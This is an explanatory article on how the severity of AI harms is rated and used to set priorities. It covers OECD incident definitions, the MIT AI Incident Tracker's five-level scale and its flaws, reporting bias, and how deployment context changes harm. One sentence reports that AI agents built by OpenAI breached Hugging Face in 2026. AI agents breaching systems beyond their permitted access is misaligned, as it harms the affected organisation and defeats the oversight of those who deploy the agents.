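# How the severity of AI harms is assessed and used to set mitigation priorities

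## What severity measures and how it differs from risk

Severity assessment means judging how bad a harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system is or would be, regardless of how likely it is. Regulators use it to decide which events companies must report. Curators of incident databases label the cases they collect by severity, and researchers use those labels to work out which kinds of harm deserve attention first.

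Two real cases illustrate what the judgement involves. Both appear in *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that has done much of the work of defining AI incidents. In the first, scammers used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to convince a woman that she was in an online relationship with Brad Pitt, then asked her for increasing sums until she had given them €830,000. In the second, a facial recognition system wrongly matched a man who lived in Atlanta to the theft of expensive handbags in Louisiana. He lost thousands of dollars and spent ten days in jail, and investigators cleared him only when they noticed a small mole on the real suspect's face.

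Reasonable people will disagree about which harm was worse. The woman lost far more money, but the authorities may yet recover some of her savings. The man lost ten days of liberty, which nobody can give back to him.

A government with one team to spare might assign it to deepfake fraud or to police use of facial recognition, and a ranking of the harms would be one input to that choice. In early December 2026 the OECD's public monitor listed about 19,500 AI incidents and hazards, most of which no official will ever examine closely. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a separate public archive, added 148 entries for May to July 2026. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) points out that organisations cannot deal with every potential risk at once. They therefore end up ranking harms whether or not they have a method for it.

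### Harm, likelihood and risk

Vei and colleagues define harm as the negative impact that an AI system's deployment or misuse has actually had. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD paper that most later work builds on, extends the term to potential damage as well. The narrower definition is more useful for discussing severity because it separates damage that people have suffered from damage that they fear.

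*Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) compares technical standards and laws and finds that their definitions also differ on what counts as damage. The international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles limits harm to physical injury and damage to people's health. Under that definition, neither opening case clearly involves harm unless the victims' distress counts as damage to health. A broader safety guide from the same standards bodies adds damage to property and the environment, which arguably covers the €830,000 but still excludes most of what happened to the man in jail. The European Union's data protection regulation, written with breaches of personal data in mind, covers both cases because it includes fraud, financial loss, discrimination and damage to reputation. So the choice of definition can exclude a case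 from the comparison before anyone rates it.

Severity is how bad the harm is. Likelihood is the chance that it occurs, usually within some period. Risk combines the two. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a plain-language guide to the definitions, gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. The severity is higher there because more people are exposed, while the likelihood of an explosion is the same.

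Of the two opening cases, someone could consider the wrongful arrest the more severe harm and still think deepfake fraud is the larger risk. The woman's loss would be just as severe if no one else had ever fallen for such a scam, because severity doesn't depend on how often a harm happens. Online fraud of all kinds is common, and France recorded over 130,000 online scams in 2023. To estimate how common harm from false face matches is, one would need to know how many searches police forces run and how often they act on a bad result. Neither can be worked out from a single wrongful arrest.

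The usual way to combine severity and likelihood is expected harm, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $s_i$ is its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of size 500 gets the same value, 0.5, as an even chance of a harm of size 1. The formula works only if severities can be treated as ordinary numbers, and nobody has such numbers for most AI harms.

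### Incidents, hazards and the OECD's ladder

Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. These are harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights protected by law, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Both opening cases qualify. The scammers' software worked as they intended, but "use" includes deliberate misuse, and the definition counts financial loss as harm to property and psychological harm as harm to health. The face match was a malfunction that caused harm indirectly, because people had to act on it before anyone was jailed. Wrongful detention fits most naturally under violation of rights.

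An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. If investigators had spotted the mole before the arrest, the event would have been a near miss, meaning that it almost caused harm. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards. Perset and colleagues report in the 2023 stocktaking that the OECD's experts had at first given near misses their own level, between hazards and incidents, but dropped it because they saw no objective way to determine when an event had come close enough to causing harm. The scam is hard to classify for a different reason. If the woman had grown suspicious before her first transfer, her money would have been safe, but months of deception might already have hurt her, which would make the event an incident.

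Above these basic terms the OECD sets a ladder, with one side for harm that has happened and another for harm that could.

| Harm that has happened | Harm that could plausibly happen | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Hazard | Harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of rights; harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious incident | Serious hazard | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
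| Disaster | Serious hazard (no separate step) | Disruption of a community or society that may test or exceed its capacity to cope |

Every disaster is also a serious incident, and every serious incident is also an incident. The definition of a serious incident closely follows the EU's AI Act, and its obvious weakness is that it mostly explains "serious" with the word "serious". Only death and irreversibility are clearer criteria, and irreversibility appears only in the clause on infrastructure. Perset and Aranda acknowledge this, calling seriousness "highly context-dependent" and leaving each jurisdiction to define it.

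The ladder therefore does little to rank the woman's and the man's cases by severity. It seems defensible to class the €830,000 loss as serious harm to property and the ten days of wrongful detention as a serious violation of human rights. Both events would then be on the same step.

### The other dimensions of harm

Perset and Aranda list eleven dimensions of harm, including severity, drawing on more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments. A year later, the OECD published a standard form for reporting incidents in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The form has 29 criteria. Severity is one of the seven mandatory ones, and its options are the steps of the severity ladder.

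| Dimension (2024) | What it distinguishes | In the 2025 reporting framework |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Physical, psychological, reputational, economic, environmental, public interest, rights | Mandatory |
| Scope | Individual, group, organisation, society, environment | Partly, as an optional list of affected stakeholders |
| Geographic scale | From a single entity to global | Partly, as an optional list of countries |
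| Tangibility | Tangible or intangible | No criterion |
| Quantifiability | Whether anyone can put a figure on the harm | Optional field for the figures themselves |
| Materialisation | Potential or actual | Inside the severity field |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | No criterion |
| Recurrence | One-off or cumulative | No criterion |
| Impact | Direct, or indirect through a group or society | No criterion |
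| Timeframe | Short, medium or long term | No criterion, only a date of first occurrence |

Perset and colleagues began their 2025 framework with 88 candidate criteria from four existing resources, 17 of them about the details of the harm. They kept the criteria that appeared in at least three of the four resources, added others that supplied essential information, and ended up with four about harm. They don't retract the longer list anywhere in the framework, so this looks more like shortening the list than a change of mind.

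The pruning still affects the opening pair. The optional field for quantifying harm covers economic losses, deaths, injuries, the number of people affected and compensation. The €830,000 can be entered directly, but the ten days in jail fit only under "other". No field records that those days are irrecoverable, which is probably the best argument for ranking the arrest higher. The free-text description could include this, and a person might find it there, but it would not show up in a count across thousands of reports.

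The severity field has five values: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. They don't form a single scale from mild to grave, because the two hazard values describe potential harm and the other three describe actual harm. A serious hazard that nearly killed hundreds of people may call for a faster response than an incident in which someone lost fifty euros, although it comes earlier in the list.

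### Why level 4 is not twice level 2

Most severity scales are ordinal, meaning they rank levels without measuring the distance between them. An incident at level 4 is worse than one at level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Cardinal scales also measure how far apart values are. Money is the standard example, since a loss of €830,000 is twice a loss of €415,000.

Doing arithmetic on ordinal levels can produce a ranking that depends only on the choice of labels. For example, if a hospital tool has caused one incident at level 1 and one at level 4, and a hiring tool has caused two at level 3, the averages are 2.5 and 3, so the hiring tool looks worse. Relabelling the five levels as 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 preserves their order, which is all an ordinal scale specifies. But the averages become 500.5 for the hospital tool and 100 for the hiring tool, so the hospital tool now looks worse.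 The hospital tool caused the single worst incident under any labels that preserve the order.

A single severity level can also cover a very wide range of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing others' reasons. On its five-level scale, the top level for financial loss runs from \$100 billion to \$10 trillion, so two losses with the same rating can differ a hundredfold.

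Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, argue that numerical scores for AI harms are often missing or inconsistent between sources, and that an ordinal scale at least allows harms to be ranked without unjustified assumptions about how far apart they are. In the 2023 stocktaking, Perset and colleagues observe that severity terms without numbers risk being vague and subjective, while numerical thresholds can be arbitrary and hard to apply across countries, since a given sum in dollars means different things in different economies. Even when a loss can be measured in euros, twice the loss is not necessarily twice as severe, because the same loss can ruin one person and barely affect another.

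### Three uses of a severity rating

People ask for severity ratings for different purposes, and a rating that serves one may mislead in another.

The simplest purpose of a severity rating is to describe what happened. The OECD's monitor does this for large numbers of events. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a language model reads up to three news articles on each event and generates a summary and a severity label. The five-level scale in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* is also used to rate individual incidents from reports about them. These ratings can be wrong, but they describe actual events, so later evidence can correct them.

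Forecasts lack that advantage. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applied severity levels to future risks. Their top level for physical harm is more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. In the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (December 2026), Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé reserve the word "uncertainty" for cases where no one can reliably estimate the likelihood, the severity or both. They think many emerging AI risks fit this description because the historical record is short, the systems change quickly, and behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour in use.

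A severity rating can also trigger a duty or a response, such as a report to a regulator. The exact threshold then matters more than small differences in severity above or below it. When agents built by OpenAI breached the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, California officials said that the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Zaheed Kara describes this case in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* and wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses as well, so that what could have happened would also trigger the duty to report.

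*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows how a severity rating suited to one of the three purposes may not suit another. A platform for AI agents had left its database exposed. The actual harm rated 2 to 3 on a five-level scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had fully exploited the weakness. The lower rating is the right one for describing the incident, and the higher one is right for forecasting. Gomez and colleagues had set their severity trigger at level 4, so the actual harm alone would not have triggered an alert. The case drew one only because they had added a separate test for near misses.

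The severity of lethal harms still needs assessing, partly because the ladder separates them only coarsely. Under the OECD's definitions, one death is enough for a serious incident, and fifty deaths fall on the same step unless they also strain a community's capacity to cope. Knowing that death is grave gives an official little help in deciding which of two lethal failures to tackle first, or whether either should come before a system that keeps sending the wrong people to jail.

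## How a severity scale for AI incidents is built

A scale with more levels than the OECD's, and with numbers attached to them, might separate cases that the OECD's scale groups together. A well-documented public example is the scale used by the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a website that classifies about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Its designers developed the scale in stages from 2021 to 2026, and some of its oddities make sense only with that history.

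### Types of harm first, severity later

The scale's categories come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out CSET's framework for deciding whether an event involves AI harm. Someone or something must have suffered harm or faced a reasonable chance of it, and the harm must be one that would not have occurred if the AI system had been absent or had behaved differently. Hoffmann and Frase exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. They include the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona because the car's AI model struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians.

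The framework then divides harm into two groups. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can verify that it happened. It covers physical injury and death, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm can't be observed directly, even if its effects are visible. Hoffmann and Frase suggest five categories here too: harmful content, discrimination, violations of rights, damage to democratic norms and loss of privacy.

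People agree less about intangible harm than about tangible harm, which later made it harder to rate. Over a year of work on about 100 incidents, CSET's annotators identified death most consistently and disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one case, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football club kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and failed to broadcast the game. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others would count the distress of the fans or the referee as harm.

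Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread (how many people or places a harm reaches) for future work. CSET had already tried to rate severity in its first taxonomy, from 2021, in which annotators gave each incident one overall severity level. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists 46 incidents as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate, 6 as severe and 16 as unclear. "Severe" meant that a small number of people died or were gravely injured, or that there was significant disruption on at least a regional scale. Events that almost had either result also counted as severe, so a near miss could get the same rating as a death.

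The counts suggest that annotators struggled with this. They recorded deaths in 8 of 100 incidents, but they can have rated at most 7 incidents "severe" or "critical", the level above it. They must therefore have rated at least one fatal incident lower or classed it as unclear.

### Five levels and their anchors

Later work such as CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* focused on how harm happens. Mylius, a researcher outside CSET, added the severity levels. His *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate incidents in CSET's ten categories. MIT's existing classification of AI risks had no categories for deaths, financial losses or damaged property, which Mylius expected policymakers to want. He told TIME that the incident database's lack of structure made trends very difficult to see.

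The tool's language model first reads the reports on an incident, summarises them and lists the harms by category. It then rates the severity of each harm from that list alone. Mylius separated the two steps because commentary in the original reports was contributing to wrong ratings. But a harm missing from the list can't be rated properly, however clearly the reports describe it.

The first version of the scale ran from 0 to 10. In June 2025 Mylius's project replaced it with five levels, tightened the definitions and re-rated every incident (AI Incident Tracker, 2025). Each level has an anchor, which is a description or number that determines what qualifies. The table shows the anchors for five of the ten categories, in the version that MIT FutureTech, which ran the Delphi study, gave its panel.

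| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under \$10,000 | None, or brief local disruption | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | \$10,000 to \$1 million | Moderate to significant local disruption | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
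| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | \$1 million to \$100 million | Widespread regional disruption, or failure of a critical service | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | \$100 million to \$10 billion | Regional to national collapse | More than 1 million people, up to a society-wide loss of privacy | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
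| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | \$100 billion to \$10 trillion or more | Continental to global collapse | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse, or permanent authoritarian rule |

### Rating the scam and the arrest

A rater applies the scale to one category at a time. MIT FutureTech told its panel to use the highest level if several types of harm were possible. The tracker's website also lets users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category.

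In the romance scam, nobody reported a physical injury, so physical harm is at level 1. The woman lost €830,000, which is below \$1 million as long as a euro costs less than about \$1.20, so financial loss is at level 2. With a stronger euro, it would be at level 3. The scammers' fake images deceived one person, and the level 2 anchor for harmful misinformation requires thousands, so harmful content is at level 1. Infrastructure, privacy and democratic norms are also at level 1. The highest rating is 2, or "minor". The label sounds mild for a loss of €830,000 because the same five levels also have to cover losses of trillions.

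The wrongful arrest is harder to score. The man lost thousands of dollars, which is level 1 if the total was under \$10,000. Physical harm is also level 1, unless he was hurt in jail. The category that matters most is human and civil rights, where level 1 goes up to "limited restrictions" and level 2 covers significant to severe restrictions "affecting thousands". Ten days in jail is a severe restriction, which points to level 2, but it affected one person, which points to level 1.

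In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of MIT slides that uses a shortened form of the scale, Thompson assumes that raters round ambiguous cases down. Under that rule the arrest gets a 1. Read literally, the anchors therefore rank the scam above the arrest and class ten days of wrongful imprisonment as negligible. Many raters would probably ignore the word "thousands" and choose level 2, but their rating would then come from their own judgement, not the anchor.

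The problem arises because the anchors for rights combine severity and spread, which Hoffmann and Frase had meant to add separately. A very bad harm to one person can't score highly if the anchor requires thousands of victims. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page, the tracker separately records the number of people harmed or exposed, so the anchors could leave it out.

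Thompson's shortened scale uses a single set of descriptions for all intangible harms, from level 1 to level 5: minimal, limited or reversible, widespread or lasting, systemic or irreversible, and civilisational. The arrest was limited in scope, which fits level 2, but the loss of ten days is irreversible, which fits level 4. Rounding down gives a 2, the same as the scam, so the order of the two cases depends on which version of the scale the rater uses.

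### How much fits into one level

The scale distinguishes between death tolls better than the OECD's ladder does. The Uber crash, which killed one person, is at level 3. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which Hoffmann and Frase count as AI harm, killed 346 people and are at level 4. The tracker's own data appear to match this, since an extract in the paper by Giudici and colleagues lists a 2018 incident that harmed airplane passengers and crew, presumably these crashes, with a 4 for direct physical harm.

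Each level still covers a wide range. Level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths, and Level 4 covers 100 to a million, a factor of 10,000. The Boeing crashes are on the same level as a disaster that killed 900,000 people would be. A crash that kills 99 people is one level below a crash that kills 100.

The financial levels are more regular, with levels 2, 3 and 4 each spanning a factor of 100. The physical scale could have kept the same spacing with a break at 10,000 deaths, but that would have required a sixth level. Without that break, moving from level 4 to level 5 for physical harm can mean a far larger increase than moving from level 3 to level 4.

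The scale does not divide injuries into levels by number of victims, as it does deaths. Level 2 covers severe injuries without deaths, however many people are hurt, so an accident that paralysed 500 people and killed nobody would apparently be level 2. A rater could instead count 500 badly injured people as "mass casualties", which is level 4. Thompson's version removes this ambiguity because it defines levels 3 to 5 by deaths. This clearly places the accident at level 2, below any accident that kills even one person.

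The financial anchors have a different flaw, a gap between levels 4 and 5. Level 4 ends at \$10 billion and level 5 starts at \$100 billion, so a loss of \$50 billion has no level. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges the gap and explains that level 5, the catastrophic level, originally started at \$10 billion. During pilot testing the researchers concluded that this was too low, because some of the risks already caused more damage than that each year and research on global catastrophes tends to use a threshold of \$100 billion or more. They raised the start of level 5 but did not change the end of level 4. The anchors for property damage have the same gap.

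This gap caused problems for the Delphi panel. Its members distributed 100 points across the five levels for each risk, and someone who expected a \$50 billion loss had to assign points to a level whose anchor excluded that amount. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives no estimate of how much this changed the results. Thompson's version closes the gap by extending level 4 to \$100 billion.

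The reason for raising the floor also applies better to forecasts than to incidents. Annual damage from a category of risk is the total from many separate events, so a loss of \$10 billion may be ordinary for a year of online fraud but extraordinary for one scam. A floor of \$100 billion for the top level may therefore suit a panel forecasting five years of harm, but it leaves that level almost empty on an incident scale.

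### Deaths against dollars

If the same level means the same severity in every category, the anchors imply a price for a death. One can calculate it by dividing the financial loss at a given boundary by the number of deaths at the same boundary:

$$\text{implied rate} = \frac{\text{financial loss at the boundary}}{\text{deaths at the boundary}}$$

| Boundary | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied rate per death |
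|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of level 3 | 1 | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| Bottom of level 4 | 100 | \$100 million | \$1 million |
| Top of level 4, Delphi version | 1 million | \$10 billion | \$10,000 |
| Top of level 4, Thompson's version | 1 million | \$100 billion | \$100,000 |
| Bottom of level 5 | Just over 1 million | \$100 billion | About \$100,000 |

The rate is \$1 million per death at the bottom of levels 3 and 4, but falls to \$10,000 by the top of level 4. The fall is a side effect of the wide range of deaths in level 4, and probably no one involved thinks a death matters less when many others die too. The rate varies even more when deaths and losses are compared from opposite ends of a level. One death and a loss of almost \$100 million are both in level 3, as are 99 deaths and a loss of \$1 million, which is about \$10,000 per death.

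Even the steadier figure of \$1 million looks low, because US regulators commonly value a prevented death at more than \$10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. The scale therefore rates financial losses as more severe, relative to deaths, than those regulators do.

Mylius would reject the calculation. He writes that the scale measures relative severity within each category and that he does not "assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". The scale implies no exchange rate between categories if users keep them separate, but it does imply one whenever someone takes the highest rating across categories, as the Delphi panel's instructions required. On the tracker's website, a preset view from the MIT AI Risk Initiative selects incidents with severe or catastrophic harm of any type. A fraud that costs \$100 million would appear in that view next to a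 crash that kills 100 people, but a crash that kills 99 would not appear unless it also caused severe harm of another kind.

The calculation also adds up both columns without weighting, so every death counts the same, and a dollar lost by a bank counts the same as a dollar lost by a pensioner. The second assumption is already part of the financial anchors, which count only the total loss.

Comparisons with intangible harm are even less secure. The scale puts an authoritarian takeover at level 4, alongside financial losses that start at \$100 million. Most people would presumably give up far more than that to keep their country's democratic institutions. The Delphi researchers suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths, rather than with the 1 million at which level 5 starts. They think fixing such mismatches would take a separate Delphi study on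 the scale itself. That seems right, since how many deaths equal the loss of a democracy is a question of values that better incident reports won't resolve.

### Words in place of numbers

The anchors for intangible harms, such as voters' loss of trust in an election, are mostly verbal because raters have no natural unit to count, as they do with deaths or dollars.

Hoffmann and Frase describe a case that shows how much precision is lost this way. The Dutch tax authority used a risk prediction system that wrongly flagged thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud. The system disproportionately flagged immigrant families because it treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk. The authority stopped the flagged families' payments, which pushed thousands of households into debt.

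The financial harm is easy to place, at least roughly. If 1,000 households lost \$1,000 each, the total would be \$1 million, which is enough for level 3. The discrimination is harder to place. Level 2 for differential treatment covers "clear to systemic discrimination" and level 3 covers "widespread to institutionalized discrimination", and a biased model at a national tax authority seems to be both systemic and institutionalised. One rater could choose level 2, the same level as a broken leg, while another could choose level 3, the same level as a fatal accident, and the wording of the scale would support either choice.

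The anchors for rights have a similar overlap, which makes levels 2 and 3 hard to tell apart. Level 2 covers "severe restrictions" and level 3 covers "major" violations, but both refer to thousands of victims. Mylius found that the language model's ratings differed from a human's more often in these qualitative categories than in the quantitative ones.

Numeric thresholds can also rank harms wrongly. Privacy is the only intangible harm whose severity levels are defined by numbers, and those levels depend on how many people are affected, not on what leaked. If a clinic's chatbot exposed the HIV status of 900 patients, the breach would be at level 2. A leak of two million email addresses would be at level 4. Raters could agree perfectly on both ratings and still rank the less serious breach higher.

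### From ten categories to thirteen

The scale now has thirteen categories. The current description of the MIT AI Incident Tracker lists psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to tell what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse in addition to the original ten. The tracker still used ten categories in June 2026.

Psychological harm is the clearest gap in the older version. A case in which a chatbot worsened someone's delusions without causing physical injury or financial loss had no obvious place on the scale. Neither did any psychological harm to the scam victim from months of deception, or to the man from Atlanta from ten days in jail. The omission goes back to choices at CSET, whose 2021 taxonomy did include psychological harm. Annotators found it in 18 of their 100 incidents. In the 2023 version for the incident database, Hoffmann and Frase kept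 only intangible harms that came up often, mattered to policymakers and were relatively easy to assess. They left out psychological harm but mentioned it as a possible later addition.

The older scale could at least partly record the other two. Misinformation counted as harmful content, but raters could not record confusion or false beliefs that came from something other than offensive or malicious material. AI-generated sexual images of a child would also have counted as harmful content. The anchors for that category range from offensive material to incitement and radicalisation, and most describe effects on a large audience, so they fit poorly when the main victim is one child. Even with a suitable rating, such a case would have been indistinguishable in a count that also included hate speech and fake news.

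Adding categories can also increase the number of severe incidents, because an incident's highest rating can only rise or stay the same when raters add a category. If the number is higher under thirteen categories than under ten, part of the increase may come from the scale. Comparisons over time are reliable only if raters use the same version of the scale for every incident.

### What the ratings and the reports leave out

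The most detailed published figures come from data that Giudici and colleagues exported from the tracker on 10 June 2026, before the new categories were introduced. The export covers 1,498 incidents and has three ratings per category, one each for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the model inferred from the description. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) are rated level 1 and 10 are rated level 5. The remaining 322 are rated levels 2 to 4 or 0, which Giudici and colleagues treat as no recorded severity.

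Ratings are even lower for the environment. An older page of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, reports only one incident with direct environmental damage above level 1. Harmful content, by contrast, received fewer negligible ratings each year over seven years. The Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that the number of incidents with moderate or high ratings in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

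The 1,166 incidents at level 1 for financial harm include those with no reported harm of that type, and many probably had nothing to do with money. The ten incidents at level 5 are more surprising. If the tracker used the anchors in the table above, each involved a direct loss of at least \$100 billion. Stock market crashes might explain some, since Hoffmann and Frase note that trading algorithms have played a part in several. The language model may also have misrated some, so anyone who wants to cite the ten should read the reports first. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) mentions that language models can invent details and cluster their ratings in a narrow part of a scale, although the tracker's developers think it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other.

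Even a perfect rater could score only the incidents that people report. Submissions to the AI Incident Database are voluntary, and the tracker's own pages include a warning about sampling bias. Hoffmann and Frase found that more than 99% of the database's reports in March 2023 were in English, so it probably misses many incidents outside English-speaking countries. They also expected it to contain too many newsworthy harms and too few incidents from before a system's release, because developers rarely publish information about that stage. In the tracker's figures, no more than a few percent of incidents in any year come from before deployment, which fits that expectation.

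The reports may also be wrong. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently judge every claim, so a severity rating reflects what someone alleged.

Research on harm to children shows how much the choice of database matters. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents in which a minor plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. The last figure may understate that database's coverage if the researchers removed duplicates. Even so, someone who relied on the AI Incident Database alone might conclude that harm to children is much rarer than the OECD's data suggest.

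Reporting bias affects severity ratings in two opposite ways. Journalists prefer dramatic events, which should make the average recorded incident more severe than the average incident overall. But reports often lack details, and a harm that nobody mentions gets the lowest rating. Which effect is larger probably varies by type of harm, since a death is likely to be in the headline but a victim's later debts may never be reported.

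Trends are uncertain for a related reason. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats estimates from incident databases as lower bounds, which is sensible for the amount of harm in any one period but works less well for changes between periods. If reporters covered 5% of incidents one year and 10% the next, recorded harm would double even if actual harm stayed the same. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the reported incidents in the tracker, after a steep rise since 2022. Some of that rise is surely real, but deepfakes are also newsworthy, and the data can't separate real growth from increased coverage.

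Better reporting would not help with diffuse harms, which build up across many events. The tracker's developers state that the scale doesn't capture these harms, such as the displacement of workers, because it rates individual incidents. In the June 2026 export, only 24 of the 1,498 incidents came under socioeconomic and environmental harms. Yet the Delphi panel still considered five risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic after pragmatic mitigation, and three of them belong to that group: inequality and unemployment, environmental harm, and the centralisation of power.

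## How context changes the severity of the same failure

People who rate an incident already know what happened, but people deciding whether to buy or approve an AI system often know only how often it fails. The same failure rate can lead to very different harm depending on where the system is used.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two companies that use the same vision model. A hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer, and patients could suffer if the model is less accurate on darker skin. A retailer uses it to process returned stock and could lose money if fraudsters exploit weaknesses in the model's image detection. Both companies control how they deploy the model, but neither controlled its training.

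### The same errors in a hospital and a shop

Saeri and colleagues describe a different failure at each company. To isolate the effect of context, suppose instead that the model makes the same errors at both. Each company checks 10,000 images a year, and 200 of them show a real problem, which is a cancer at the hospital and a worthless item sent back for a refund at the retailer. The model misses 5% of the real problems and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images. One missed cancer in five causes a death that earlier treatment would have prevented, and the average refund is \$80. All these numbers are made up for illustration.

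| | Hospital | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems missed | 10 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Harm from the misses | 2 deaths | \$800 in refunds paid by mistake |
| False alarms | 490 of 9,800 | 490 of 9,800 |
| Harm from the false alarms | 490 unnecessary biopsies | \$39,200 in refunds refused to honest customers |

On the MIT tracker's scale, a missed cancer that kills one patient is at level 3, and a mistaken refund of \$80 is at level 1. Even if a rater treated a year of mistaken refunds as one incident, the retailer would have to make 12,500 of them to reach \$1 million, where level 3 starts. At the same error rate and the same share of worthless items, the retailer would have to check 12.5 million returns to make that many mistakes.

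Context also changes which kind of error is worse. At the hospital, misses do more harm, assuming that a biopsy after a false alarm leaves only a small scar and a few days of anxiety. At the shop, false alarms cost 49 times as much as misses, and customers bear that cost. Reducing false alarms by accepting more misses would therefore help the shop's customers but endanger the hospital's patients.

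### The United Nations test

A test from human rights policy explains most of the difference between the hospital and the shop. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* set out what governments and companies should do about human rights abuses that involve business. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011, but they are not legally binding. Principle 14 applies to companies of every size, though their effort may vary with their circumstances and the severity of the harm they do. The criteria for severity in its commentary are "scale, scope and irremediable character".

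*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a United Nations guide to the principles, defines these terms. Scale means how grave the impact is. Scope means how many people it affects or will affect. Irremediable character means any limits on restoring those people to a situation at least as good as the one they were in before, and compensation counts only to the extent that it can do this. An impact can be severe on one criterion alone, although graver and more widespread impacts are often harder to remedy.

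This last rule affects how we rate the case of the man from Atlanta who spent ten days in jail. On a literal reading of the MIT anchors, his case scored 1 because he was the only victim. Under the UN test, the impact can reasonably be called severe even with one victim.

The test works well for recognizing grave harms that affect few people, but it is less useful for ranking harms because it has no levels of severity. The woman who lost €830,000 could also claim a severe impact, at least until she recovers the money.

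A small company can still cause severe harm. The UN guide gives the example of a firm with fewer than ten staff that trades minerals from a conflict area where mining is linked to abuses. By the same reasoning, a three-person start-up with a skin cancer app may need more elaborate safety checks than a large retailer needs for its returns system.

### What makes a failure worse

The three criteria are broad, so a rater applying them to an AI system has to look at more specific factors. The most obvious is how grave the harm is for each person, which separates a death from a mistaken refund. Gravity also varies within the hospital, because some skin cancers spread quickly and others rarely spread. A single miss rate for all skin cancers would hide this difference.

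A failure can affect more people without increasing the risk to each one. If 50 hospitals used the model in the same way, expected deaths would rise from 2 to 100 a year, but each patient would be in no more danger than before. This is a good reason to record the gravity of the harm separately from the number of people affected. A total loss of \$39,200 could mean that 490 shoppers lost \$80 each or that one pensioner lost their savings.

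Irreversibility is what makes the hospital's misses so much worse than its false alarms. A biopsy wound heals, but no one can undo a death or a cancer that has spread. A payment to the patient's family would not restore the earlier situation, so under the UN's definition the death would remain irremediable. (Laws that use irreversibility as a threshold may define it differently.)

The severity of a reversible harm also depends on whether the people affected can get it reversed. An honest customer whose refund the model refuses can ask staff to look at the item. If staff corrected 90% of the wrong refusals, 49 customers would lose a total of \$3,920, instead of 490 losing \$39,200. If customers could complain only to a chatbot that repeated the model's decisions, they would lose the full \$39,200, even though the model was equally accurate in both cases.

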